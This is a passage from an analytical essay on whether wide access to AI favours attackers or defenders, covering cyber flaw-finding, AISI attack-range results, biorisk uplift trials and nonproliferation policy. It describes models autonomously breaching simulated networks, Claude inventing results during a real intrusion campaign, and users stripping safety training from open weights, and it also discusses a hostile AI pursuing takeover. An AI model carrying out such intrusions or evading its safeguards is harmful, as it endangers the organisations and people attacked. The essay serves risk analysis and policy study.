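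The balance between attack and defence differs for each kind of attack. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the belief in a single balance the most important misconception about the subject. Even the same defence can be strong or weak depending on what the attacker wants. A filter that stops 99% of fraudulent emails protects a company well from a criminal who needs a hundred replies, but badly from a spy who needs one.

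*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage in computing today, but have reached no consensus. It examines which way AI might shift the balance, without trying to settle who has the advantage now. The direction of that shift is also what matters for the third premise, because a field that favours attackers now could still become safer once everyone has AI.

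### Why more effort can help attackers first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, point out that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can walk round it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as effective. Their example is the Maginot Line, fortifications that France did not extend along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. They think the German invasion of 1940 might have gone notably better for the defenders if France and Germany had both had twice the resources.

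Small numbers can illustrate their calculation for an invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each side can use at most 100 soldiers at any one crossing, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to get through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly. With 100 soldiers on each side, the defender has ten at every crossing. The attacker sends all 100 to one crossing, loses 20 and gets 80 through. With 200 on each side, the attacker can storm two crossings and get 120 through. But with 500 on each side, the defender has 50 at every crossing and no attackers get through.

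Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. As both sides put in more effort, the attacker benefits at first by exploiting gaps, but eventually the defender covers almost all of them. In both of their main examples, the number of places to attack is limited, and a defender who covers a place as well as the attacker does will hold it. They doubt that missile defence meets the conditions for this pattern, though defence against drone swarms might.

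### A program with 100 flaws

Their other main example is software. An attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't found, which security researchers call zero days. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. (This *p* is unrelated to the chance of catastrophe in the first section.) On average the attacker finds 100*p* flaws. The defender misses a share 1 − *p* of those, leaving 100*p*(1 − *p*) that the attacker can use.

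| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if defenders fix 60% of what they find in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 40 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers have the most flaws to use when both sides have moderately capable AI. Giving both sides an AI that raises their chance of finding each flaw from 10% to 50% nearly triples the number of flaws the attacker can use. A much better AI reduces the number to about one. The moderately capable AI that supporters of wide access want to spread could therefore leave people more exposed than no AI at all.

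At low levels of skill, looking for flaws does defenders little good. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker will have found only about one of the defender's ten. The security researcher Eric Rescorla made a similar argument in 2005. He thought attackers were unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so looking harder would barely reduce the number attackers had available. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this for small efforts but not for very large ones.

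Slow repair can cancel the later gain. If defenders find 99 of the 100 flaws but fix only 60% of those before an attack, about 40 remain open, and the attacker knows almost all of them. If defenders fix less than half of what they find, every improvement in the AI gives the attacker more usable flaws. When both sides find 99%, defenders would have to fix about 92% of their discoveries in time to get back to the nine usable flaws in the first row.

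Averages also make the defender look safer than it is, because one flaw may be enough for an attack. In the bottom row, even with perfect repair, the attacker has about a 63% chance of holding at least one usable flaw. The attacker may need several, though, particularly in a network with more than one layer of protection.

The calculation assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. However, two copies of the same AI may notice the same mistakes in a program, whereas two people might well notice different ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that discoveries by highly optimised tools could overlap more than people's do, and that this would help the defender. If both sides found exactly the same flaws and defenders fixed them all at once, the attacker would have no flaws left to use. This is a good argument for letting defenders use the same AI as attackers. Slow repair would still be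 a problem, because even with complete overlap, 60% repair would leave about 40 usable flaws at the highest level of skill.

Which side gets the better AI first can matter more than which side is more skilled. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the better AI raises the share a side finds from 10% to 50%, and defenders fix what they find. If attackers get the AI first, they have 45 flaws they can use. If defenders get it first, attackers have five. A head start could therefore get defenders through the most dangerous stage before attackers reach it.

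The later system may be able to find flaws that both attackers and defenders missed. If there are 100 flaws and it can find them all, defenders who used a moderately capable AI to find and fix 50 would still leave it 50 to exploit. They would leave only one if their AI found 99 and they fixed every flaw it found. So finding flaws in advance protects people against the later system only if the earlier AI is already very good at finding them, or if other protections limit what an intruder can do once inside.

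### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test how far a model can carry an attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack, and AISI later tested GLM-5.2 on it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

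A newer version of Mythos Preview did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, which centres on industrial equipment, in three of ten. AISI had also been tracking the longest hacking tasks, measured in human working time, that models could complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But the test set included only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the latest models were nearly too capable for it to measure.

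These early ranges were small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. An older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The range had taken five months to design and build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

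The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Open-weight models can be even cheaper, but they are less skilled. In July AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at an older range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither open model got as far as Opus 4.6.

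AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. The network ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms. AISI had also disabled one important Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Real companies have more clutter, more users and usually some cloud services. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since bigger budgets or a skilled human partner could improve them.

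The lack of defenders matters most for the third premise, because a test without them measures what attackers gain from AI but not what defenders gain. A good security team would probably notice a fifteen-hour attack, though a hospital with nobody watching its network over a weekend could easily miss all of it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes simulated networks in which AI agents defend as well as attack, and finds that the AI defenders significantly reduce the attackers' success. This suggests that some of the attackers' advantage in AISI's tests came from having no opponent.

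AISI has also used AI for defence. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its engineers had frontier models search the institute's own cloud research platform for setup mistakes. A company can search its own systems the same way, with permission and full access that an intruder doesn't start with.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, used AI to find at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. By October, Anthropic had found about 5,500 more in open-source software, and more than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times as great, because only some partners had answered its survey.

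Checking possible flaws in software has also become cheap. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a November 2026 editorial, says that an AI tool Microsoft tested on Linux, the operating system behind most servers, took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw.

Fixes have lagged far behind discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the software flaws it has found. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in the ledger in early September. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

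Anthropic had published details of only 7,349 findings, and 2,073 of those were duplicates or withdrawn. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the remaining 5,276, which is a fairer measure of the repair rate than their 0.6% share of all findings. Some maintainers may also have repaired flaws before the ledger was updated. The ledger can't include most of the 129,000 flaws that Glasswing partners found, so it doesn't show how many Apple, Microsoft and the others repaired in their own products. Large companies with paid security staff probably did much better than volunteers.

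Volunteers have to read each report before they can fix anything. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a program that many devices use to transfer data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic claimed that 94.2% of its findings were real. curl is only one project, and a maintainer can agree that a report describes a bug without considering it a security risk, but sorting the reports still takes time.

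A fix also has to reach the people who use the software. The Times Leader editorial cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that criminals were known to be exploiting in 2025, and says that many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical ones. If defenders repaired 26% of the flaws they found in the example of 100, the attacker would have about 44 usable flaws when both sides found half of them and about 74 when both found 99%, so the number would keep rising as AI improved. The comparison is rough, because organisations eventually fix more than they manage in the first months, but 26% is far enough below one half to be worrying.

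There is little sign yet that defenders have nearly finished finding the flaws. If they had, further searching would turn up fewer and fewer, but Anthropic added thousands in a single autumn. Part of the reason may be that it was searching more programs.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the agency now advises organisations to deal with flaws much faster, within hours, and to disconnect old systems that they can't scan, update or monitor. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy technology chief, admitted that none of this advice was new, and cautioned that the tests don't prove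 AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

### Attacks on record

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for a handful of decisions. But Claude sometimes overstated or invented results, so the attackers had to check them.

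The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department in 2026. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from polishing a fraudulent email to running most of the operation, so we can't tell from a list of incidents how many would have failed without AI. Successful defences are even harder to count, because the news rarely covers attacks that a better filter stopped.

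So far there is little sign that the many open flaws have led to a wave of successful attacks. According to the Times Leader editorial, a Google report found that the number of flaws disclosed each month roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, but that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of them. VulnCheck had traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two. The editorial concludes that defenders have at least a temporary advantage.

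These low rates may mean that most flaws are of little use to an attacker, in which case a long list of unfixed ones is less alarming than it looks. Or attackers may be short of skilled people and so use only the flaws that are most useful to them. CNAS (2025), an American defence think tank, argues that human working time often limits cyberattacks, because people have to plan and synchronise complicated operations well in advance. Sufficiently capable AI could remove that limit. If a shortage of skilled people is keeping the rates low, they could rise quickly once attackers no longer depend mostly on human labour.

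Those readings lead to different advice. If most flaws are useless to attackers, maintainers should fix the few that matter and can safely let the queue grow. If attackers simply lack the staff to exploit more flaws, they could use the ones in the queue later. Either way, maintainers should first fix flaws that are both easy to reach and already known to criminals.

### Whether defence wins in the end

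Boaz Barak thinks computer security probably favours defence. Writing on Windows on Theory, he argues that software is insecure today partly because companies earn more from adding features than from removing flaws, and because the harm from a flaw often falls on others. He contrasts this with TeX, a typesetting program. Its creator, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected mistakes since, so few remain. Barak argues that if AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws.

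In the longer term he hopes AI will make it practical to prove mathematically that large, widely used programs do what they should. He also expects people and AI to make different mistakes, so a hospital clerk and an AI checking the same suspicious message would together be harder to fool than either alone. Vitalik Buterin also expects computer security to favour defenders in the end. Software makers have a lasting advantage because they can search a program for flaws before they release it, while outsiders normally have to wait until afterwards.

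The TeX example has limited application because most software companies won't stop adding features. When AI makes programming easier, they can write more repairs, but also far more new code with new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their calculation that no new flaws appear during the contest, and they say that defence would clearly win if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones arrived. If a company used AI to write twice as much code of the same quality, the 100 flaws in the example would become 200 and each count of usable flaws would double.

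Barak also suggests that securing many different systems may partly mean securing one AI layer that protects them all. One update to that layer could help millions of customers, but it would also give attackers a single, very valuable target. His hope is more persuasive if several independent companies provide the layer and a failure in one doesn't expose every system.

Old systems that nobody updates will never get the benefit. The NCSC's advice to disconnect them is sound, but a water company can't always disconnect an old pump controller without interrupting the water supply. AI might help the company design a barrier around the controller, but someone still has to install, test and maintain it.

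The number of targets helps attackers as well. If 95% of 10,000 companies install an update promptly, a criminal group still has 500 vulnerable targets and can try them all with very little effort. Such attacks would harm those companies and their customers, but they would be far from enough to overpower a society. The threat is more serious if the attacker is an AI that uses the machines it captures as computing power for its next attack.

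Attackers may also keep adopting new tools first, as Toner expects. Defence could still win eventually, but slower adoption affects whether it does so before the later system arrives.

The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues that technologies expected to upset the balance between attack and defence have generally not done so. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises his evidence from computing, where attackers and defenders both became far more capable over the last century, but attacks didn't become more common relative to how much people used the technology. If AI follows the pattern, both sides will improve and daily life will go on much as before.

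Tabarrok's evidence includes the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to his essay, finds the stability interesting but objects that deaths do not measure the balance. A country that knows it can't defend itself may surrender without a battle, so easier conquest could even mean fewer deaths. Past stability also took a great deal of work by defenders, who usually had years to respond. A century-long average is little help in judging how bad a three-year gap within it could be.

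On this evidence, the third premise is plausible for well-maintained software in the long run but doubtful for most other software now. Wide access to AI would help defenders most if it came with automatic updates, paid help for volunteer maintainers, and an AI product that small organisations could trust to install repairs. Without these, wide access mainly lets more people find flaws that are already awaiting repair.

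### Beyond computing

Computing may be one of the better cases for defence, even though Barten and Martin think attack currently has a moderate advantage there. In their analysis of a world with many powerful AIs, they give attack a strong advantage in biology, and their answers for the other fields are mostly "unclear" or "it depends". They stress that these estimates are speculative. The next section examines how AI might spread dangerous abilities in biology.

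Barten and Martin consider two kinds of information attack: propaganda aimed at whole populations and persuasion aimed at one person. They suspect that attack may have the advantage in propaganda. AI can produce huge numbers of false stories, but it can also help people check where a story came from, and the result depends partly on whether truth tends to prevail once people hear both sides. In the second case, an AI might learn which arguments work on a particular power station manager, while another AI warns her that somebody is manipulating her. Barten and Martin don't know whether AI can overcome strong convictions, or whether a defensive adviser could reliably prevent it.

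Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning helps explain why persuasion may be harder to defend against than attacks on software. A given version of a program has a limited number of flaws, and each one stays fixed once its maker repairs it. Nobody can list all the arguments that might mislead a person, and someone who has learned to recognise one trick may still fall for another. Defenders may therefore never come close to covering them all. Wide access could still help people practise, but there is less reason than with software to expect attack's early advantage to disappear as AI becomes more capable.

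Barten and Martin expect the balance between physical attack and defence to depend on the situation. AI could make attackers' drones more effective and give defenders better surveillance and a faster response. Much depends on how quickly governments can buy and install equipment. An AI might design a good defence for an airport in a week, but the airport would still have to order it, find somewhere to put it and train people to use it.

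Another proposed defence is economic. Trustworthy AI systems would take up the jobs and markets that a hostile AI might use to earn money. But law-abiding systems can fill only legal markets, so a hostile AI could still steal, and it might not need much money anyway.

Barten and Martin's most important claim is their "single domain theorem". If attack can win in just one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then success in all the others doesn't save the defenders. This is nearly true by definition, and its force depends on whether winning in one field would be enough for a takeover. An AI that could defraud every bank in a country would do terrible damage, but to take over it would still have to overcome the country's army.

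Defenders can't simply average the balance between attack and defence across fields, because an attacker needs only one route to succeed. Several layers of protection on the same route make an attack much harder. If an attacker has to pass three independent layers and has a 10% chance at each, it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts on average. Separate routes make an attack easier. If there are five ways to take over, and the defences on each have an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is about 41%. If better AI raised the figure to 99% for just one of those routes, computer security, the overall chance of failure would fall only to about 35%.

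## Harm on the way: the spread of dangerous capabilities

A contagious disease spreads by itself once released, while people have to design, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine. This makes biology the hardest case for the fourth premise, that people suffer less harm on the way to the later system than they gain in protection against it. A single biological attack might do enough harm to outweigh that protection, whereas in most other fields many small harms would have to add up first.

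### How many people might try

Suppose each person who wants to carry out a biological attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. If 1,000 such people act independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. With 10,000 people it is about 63%, although none of them has become more capable. The number of people with access therefore matters even if almost all of them are harmless.

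In the first section's example, wide access remained safer until the chance of an earlier catastrophe reached about 6.8%. Suppose the later system is two years away and one successful attack in ten grows into a catastrophe. Then the chance of a catastrophe before the later system arrives is about 2% with 1,000 attackers and 18% with 10,000. Wide access would be safer in the first case but not the second, and nobody knows how many attackers there would be.

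Estimates of how many people would try are little more than guesses. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the biological expertise. The article also quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, one of whom will eventually act if AI makes killing millions easy. Both men could be right, since even one person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

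The chance that each attacker succeeds is just as uncertain. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult with some trained scientists, tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and failed. It killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, said that a lack of expertise was one of the major reasons why past attempts to make biological weapons failed. If he is right, AI could remove a long-standing obstacle to such attacks by supplying that expertise.

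Attacks may not be independent of one another. A successful attack could inspire imitators and teach them a method, while a failed one could alert the police to other attackers. Access to AI adds to the danger only if it lets people do something they couldn't have done without it.

### What a model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the extra danger a model creates, beyond what existing technology already allows, its marginal risk. An open model that repeats what is already on Wikipedia adds little risk, however alarming the information looks. To measure marginal risk, a researcher must first specify who would misuse the model and how, how much of that harm already happens, and which defences exist. The researcher can then estimate how much risk the model adds and how easily defenders could respond, and should state the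 assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven studies they examined had left some of this out. They conclude only that none of the six could show on its own that open models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what people can already get elsewhere.

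The method doesn't always favour openness. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent. People could already make these in Photoshop, but open models made it much easier, and many run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, assuming AI wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. An open model that can write a working attack on Firefox for about $1,000 is a good reason to repeat that assessment.

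How much danger a release seems to add depends on which models it is compared with. When OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that biological work requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so an attacker who couldn't get OpenAI's model would have lost very little.

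That is a fair defence of one release, but every developer can use it in turn. If ten releases in a row each make an attack only 10% more likely to succeed, attacks end up 2.6 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start. A government that wants to know whether open models as a whole have made people less safe has to compare today's world with one without them, even if the developer of the next model reasonably compares it with the last.

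### A trial with 153 novices

The best available comparison of this kind for biology is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' filters for dangerous biology off.

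The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that doctors use in gene therapy. Both groups had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory methods or told them which materials to use. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

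The main test was whether each participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). A difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also started more of the tasks and had got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. AI could therefore increase the number of attackers as well as their skill, because more people may begin a hard project if AI makes it look manageable.

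In a later analysis that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. Gains could multiply across steps, so a gain of 1.4 times at each of three independent steps would make success about 2.7 times as likely. But the same able people tend to pass several steps, and the estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3, again with a wide range.

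If AI made each attacker 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the yearly chance of an attack by at least one of 1,000 people would rise from about 10% to 13%. If it made them 2.6 times as likely, the chance would rise to 23%. These figures extrapolate beyond what the trial can support, because it left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and didn't require anyone to combine the steps into one project.

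The trial was also too small to measure AI's effect reliably. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Its results make a very large effect unlikely, but they can't show that AI gave no help.

In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the trial's authors writes that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. He adds that such trials could understate what happens outside the laboratory, because people may need a long time to learn to use AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, those who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells.

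The models' mistakes are another explanation. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Better models may help novices considerably if bad advice was a large part of the obstacle, but may not help much if the main obstacle was hands-on skill. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and added GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By late 2026 all of these were more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

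### More recent evidence

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on problems relevant to biological weapons. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9).

On one of the tests in that study, a set of hard questions about failed virus experiments, human experts averaged 22% and novices with AI averaged 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, so the novices scored about half as well as the AI alone. They could become more dangerous without a better model if they learned to use AI properly or left more of the work to it.

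The same article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. This does not show that the models do help, since a developer may be unable to rule it out simply because its old tests have become too easy. But in December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that major models could reliably write laboratory plans for making viruses and bacteria.

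Some violent groups already use whatever AI is available to them. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria that used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other services to design explosive devices, among other purposes. Explosives are much easier to make than a pandemic virus, but most of these services were monitored, and the monitoring didn't stop the group from using them.

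AI may also help experts more than it helps novices. In August, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had helped design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, which reports the result, notes that a fairly small model can do this kind of work if trained on the right biological data. The trial with novices is weak evidence of what a skilled biologist could do with such a tool.

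### Models that nobody can recall

The METR post proposes laboratory trials about every six months, with quicker tests for each new model in between. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than anybody thought, its developer will have run a higher risk for a few months but can then tighten the safeguards. The post notes that this works only if the developer can reverse the release.

Nobody can reverse the release of open weights. The developer can take down its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it can't delete copies on other people's machines, and those people can pass them on. Limiting who may download the weights doesn't help for long. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly.

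Users can also remove the safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and anyone with the weights can train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people can undo the safety training, strip out code meant to prevent harmful uses, or improve the model at a harmful task. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, but one capable person can publish the altered model for others to use without that skill.

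Researchers are trying to make such changes harder, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or removing that knowledge from a finished model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that the best removal methods withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological work, supports keeping the most dangerous abilities out of widely available models while giving approved researchers access to some of them. If that worked, a hospital could still use an open model to guard its network, because that task requires no knowledge of how to make viruses.

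People also get round the refusals of models that companies run as a service, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without checking its defences. But a company that discovers a flaw can fix its service for every user the same day, while a flawed open model remains available for as long as anybody keeps a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but cautions that this doesn't prove they are safe. The most capable open models have been available for only months.

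### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) conclude that governments should keep the most dangerous capabilities from most people. They would spread a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more, they consider the choice debatable when it can do only local harm, and would restrict it when the harm could be catastrophic.

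By this rule, much of their disagreement with supporters of wide access is about the third premise. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology because cures take a long time to develop and many viruses still have none. They think the same of power grids and water systems, which often run for years without software updates. They accept that defenders do better with frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser.

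Hendrycks and colleagues base their plan on the control of nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale, inspections of data centres, and chips that can report which country they are in. Companies would guard their models' weights well enough to prevent theft by terrorist groups or by employees who believe AI should be free to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect companies to keep out a superpower's spies. They think publishing the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction might be far worse than losing them to a rival state, because terrorists are more likely than a state to use such weapons.

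They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The public could still use AI through services that refuse dangerous requests, and virologists could have fuller access after proving who they are. Much of this is compatible with wide access, because most of what people need in order to prepare for the later system has nothing to do with making viruses.

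The ban may come too late, at least if test scores decide when a model counts as an expert. In August 2025 the best models on OpenAI's biology test, some of them open, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would score. The laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that such scores show expert ability. So governments would have to choose between a test that models pass long before they are dangerous and a laboratory trial that takes a year to prepare.

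### An ability that keeps getting cheaper

Toner wrote her case for adaptation buffers partly as a reply to this plan. She distinguishes restrictions on the frontier from restrictions on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive every year, so only a few companies can do it, and a government can watch them. But once somebody has achieved a fixed ability, reproducing it gets cheaper every year.

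In a made-up example, an ability costs $100 million to build at first, and the cost falls by 90% each year. After two years it costs $1 million, and a government has to watch thousands of companies instead of a handful. After four years it costs $10,000, and the government has to watch anyone who can spend that much. Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants but eventually have to search people's gardens, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

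Toner thinks controls on chips could limit who builds the enormous data centres that train frontier models, but they can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. They are even less effective against specialised biological models, which may never have needed a large data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They concede that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, but say it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Their position is therefore closer to Toner's than she suggests when she describes them as wanting to restrict access indefinitely. The remaining dispute is over how much time restriction can gain and how much intrusion that time justifies. A year's delay might be enough to stockpile masks, but probably not to fit better air filters in most public buildings.

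Some people are more hopeful about the falling cost because they think defenders can always use this year's best AI against attackers who have last year's. Toner thinks this can work to some extent. It works less well in biology than in computing, because a vaccine that an AI designs in a day still has to be tested in trials and manufactured.

An attacker also needs genetic material, equipment and practical skill. Releasing a model's weights doesn't make these available to everyone, so governments can restrict access to them. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Such rules would have been worth having without AI, and they work whether the attacker's instructions come from a chatbot or a textbook.

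### What enforcement would cost

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both worked on the paper about marginal risk, examine the drawbacks of restriction in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the usual democratic process. They accept that such measures can sometimes be justified, but want stronger reasons for them than for ordinary laws.

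They argue that serious nonproliferation would have to reach open models and eventually public services, so officials would decide which research and products people may publish. Since AI won't be the last powerful digital technology, officials would probably keep these powers. Their best historical example is encryption, whose export the American government once restricted. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

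Encryption is an easier case for wide access than a virus, because criminals couldn't use encryption to start an epidemic. The essay is more persuasive when it argues against relying on restriction alone. If one discovery makes dangerous models cheap to train, a society that has spent ten years guarding chips without preparing its hospitals will be in a terrible position.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restrictions. For biology, this means screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. They admit that American governments have done little of this. It requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to provide money, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This weakens their case somewhat, because if a government is too disorganised to build resilience, rejecting a clumsy restriction may leave it with neither.

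Restriction also requires rival governments to cooperate. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese authors, Kyle Chan proposes common safety rules so that attackers can't pick whichever country's models refuse the fewest requests. Michael O'Hanlon points out that biological laboratories and computers are harder to find than nuclear plants, and that countries have never managed to agree on inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. Qi Haotian adds that broad limits could leave poorer countries further behind, though many of them are already more exposed to cybercrime and less able to deal with it. People in those countries could bear a large share of the harm whether access is wide or restricted.

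### What people learn from early harm

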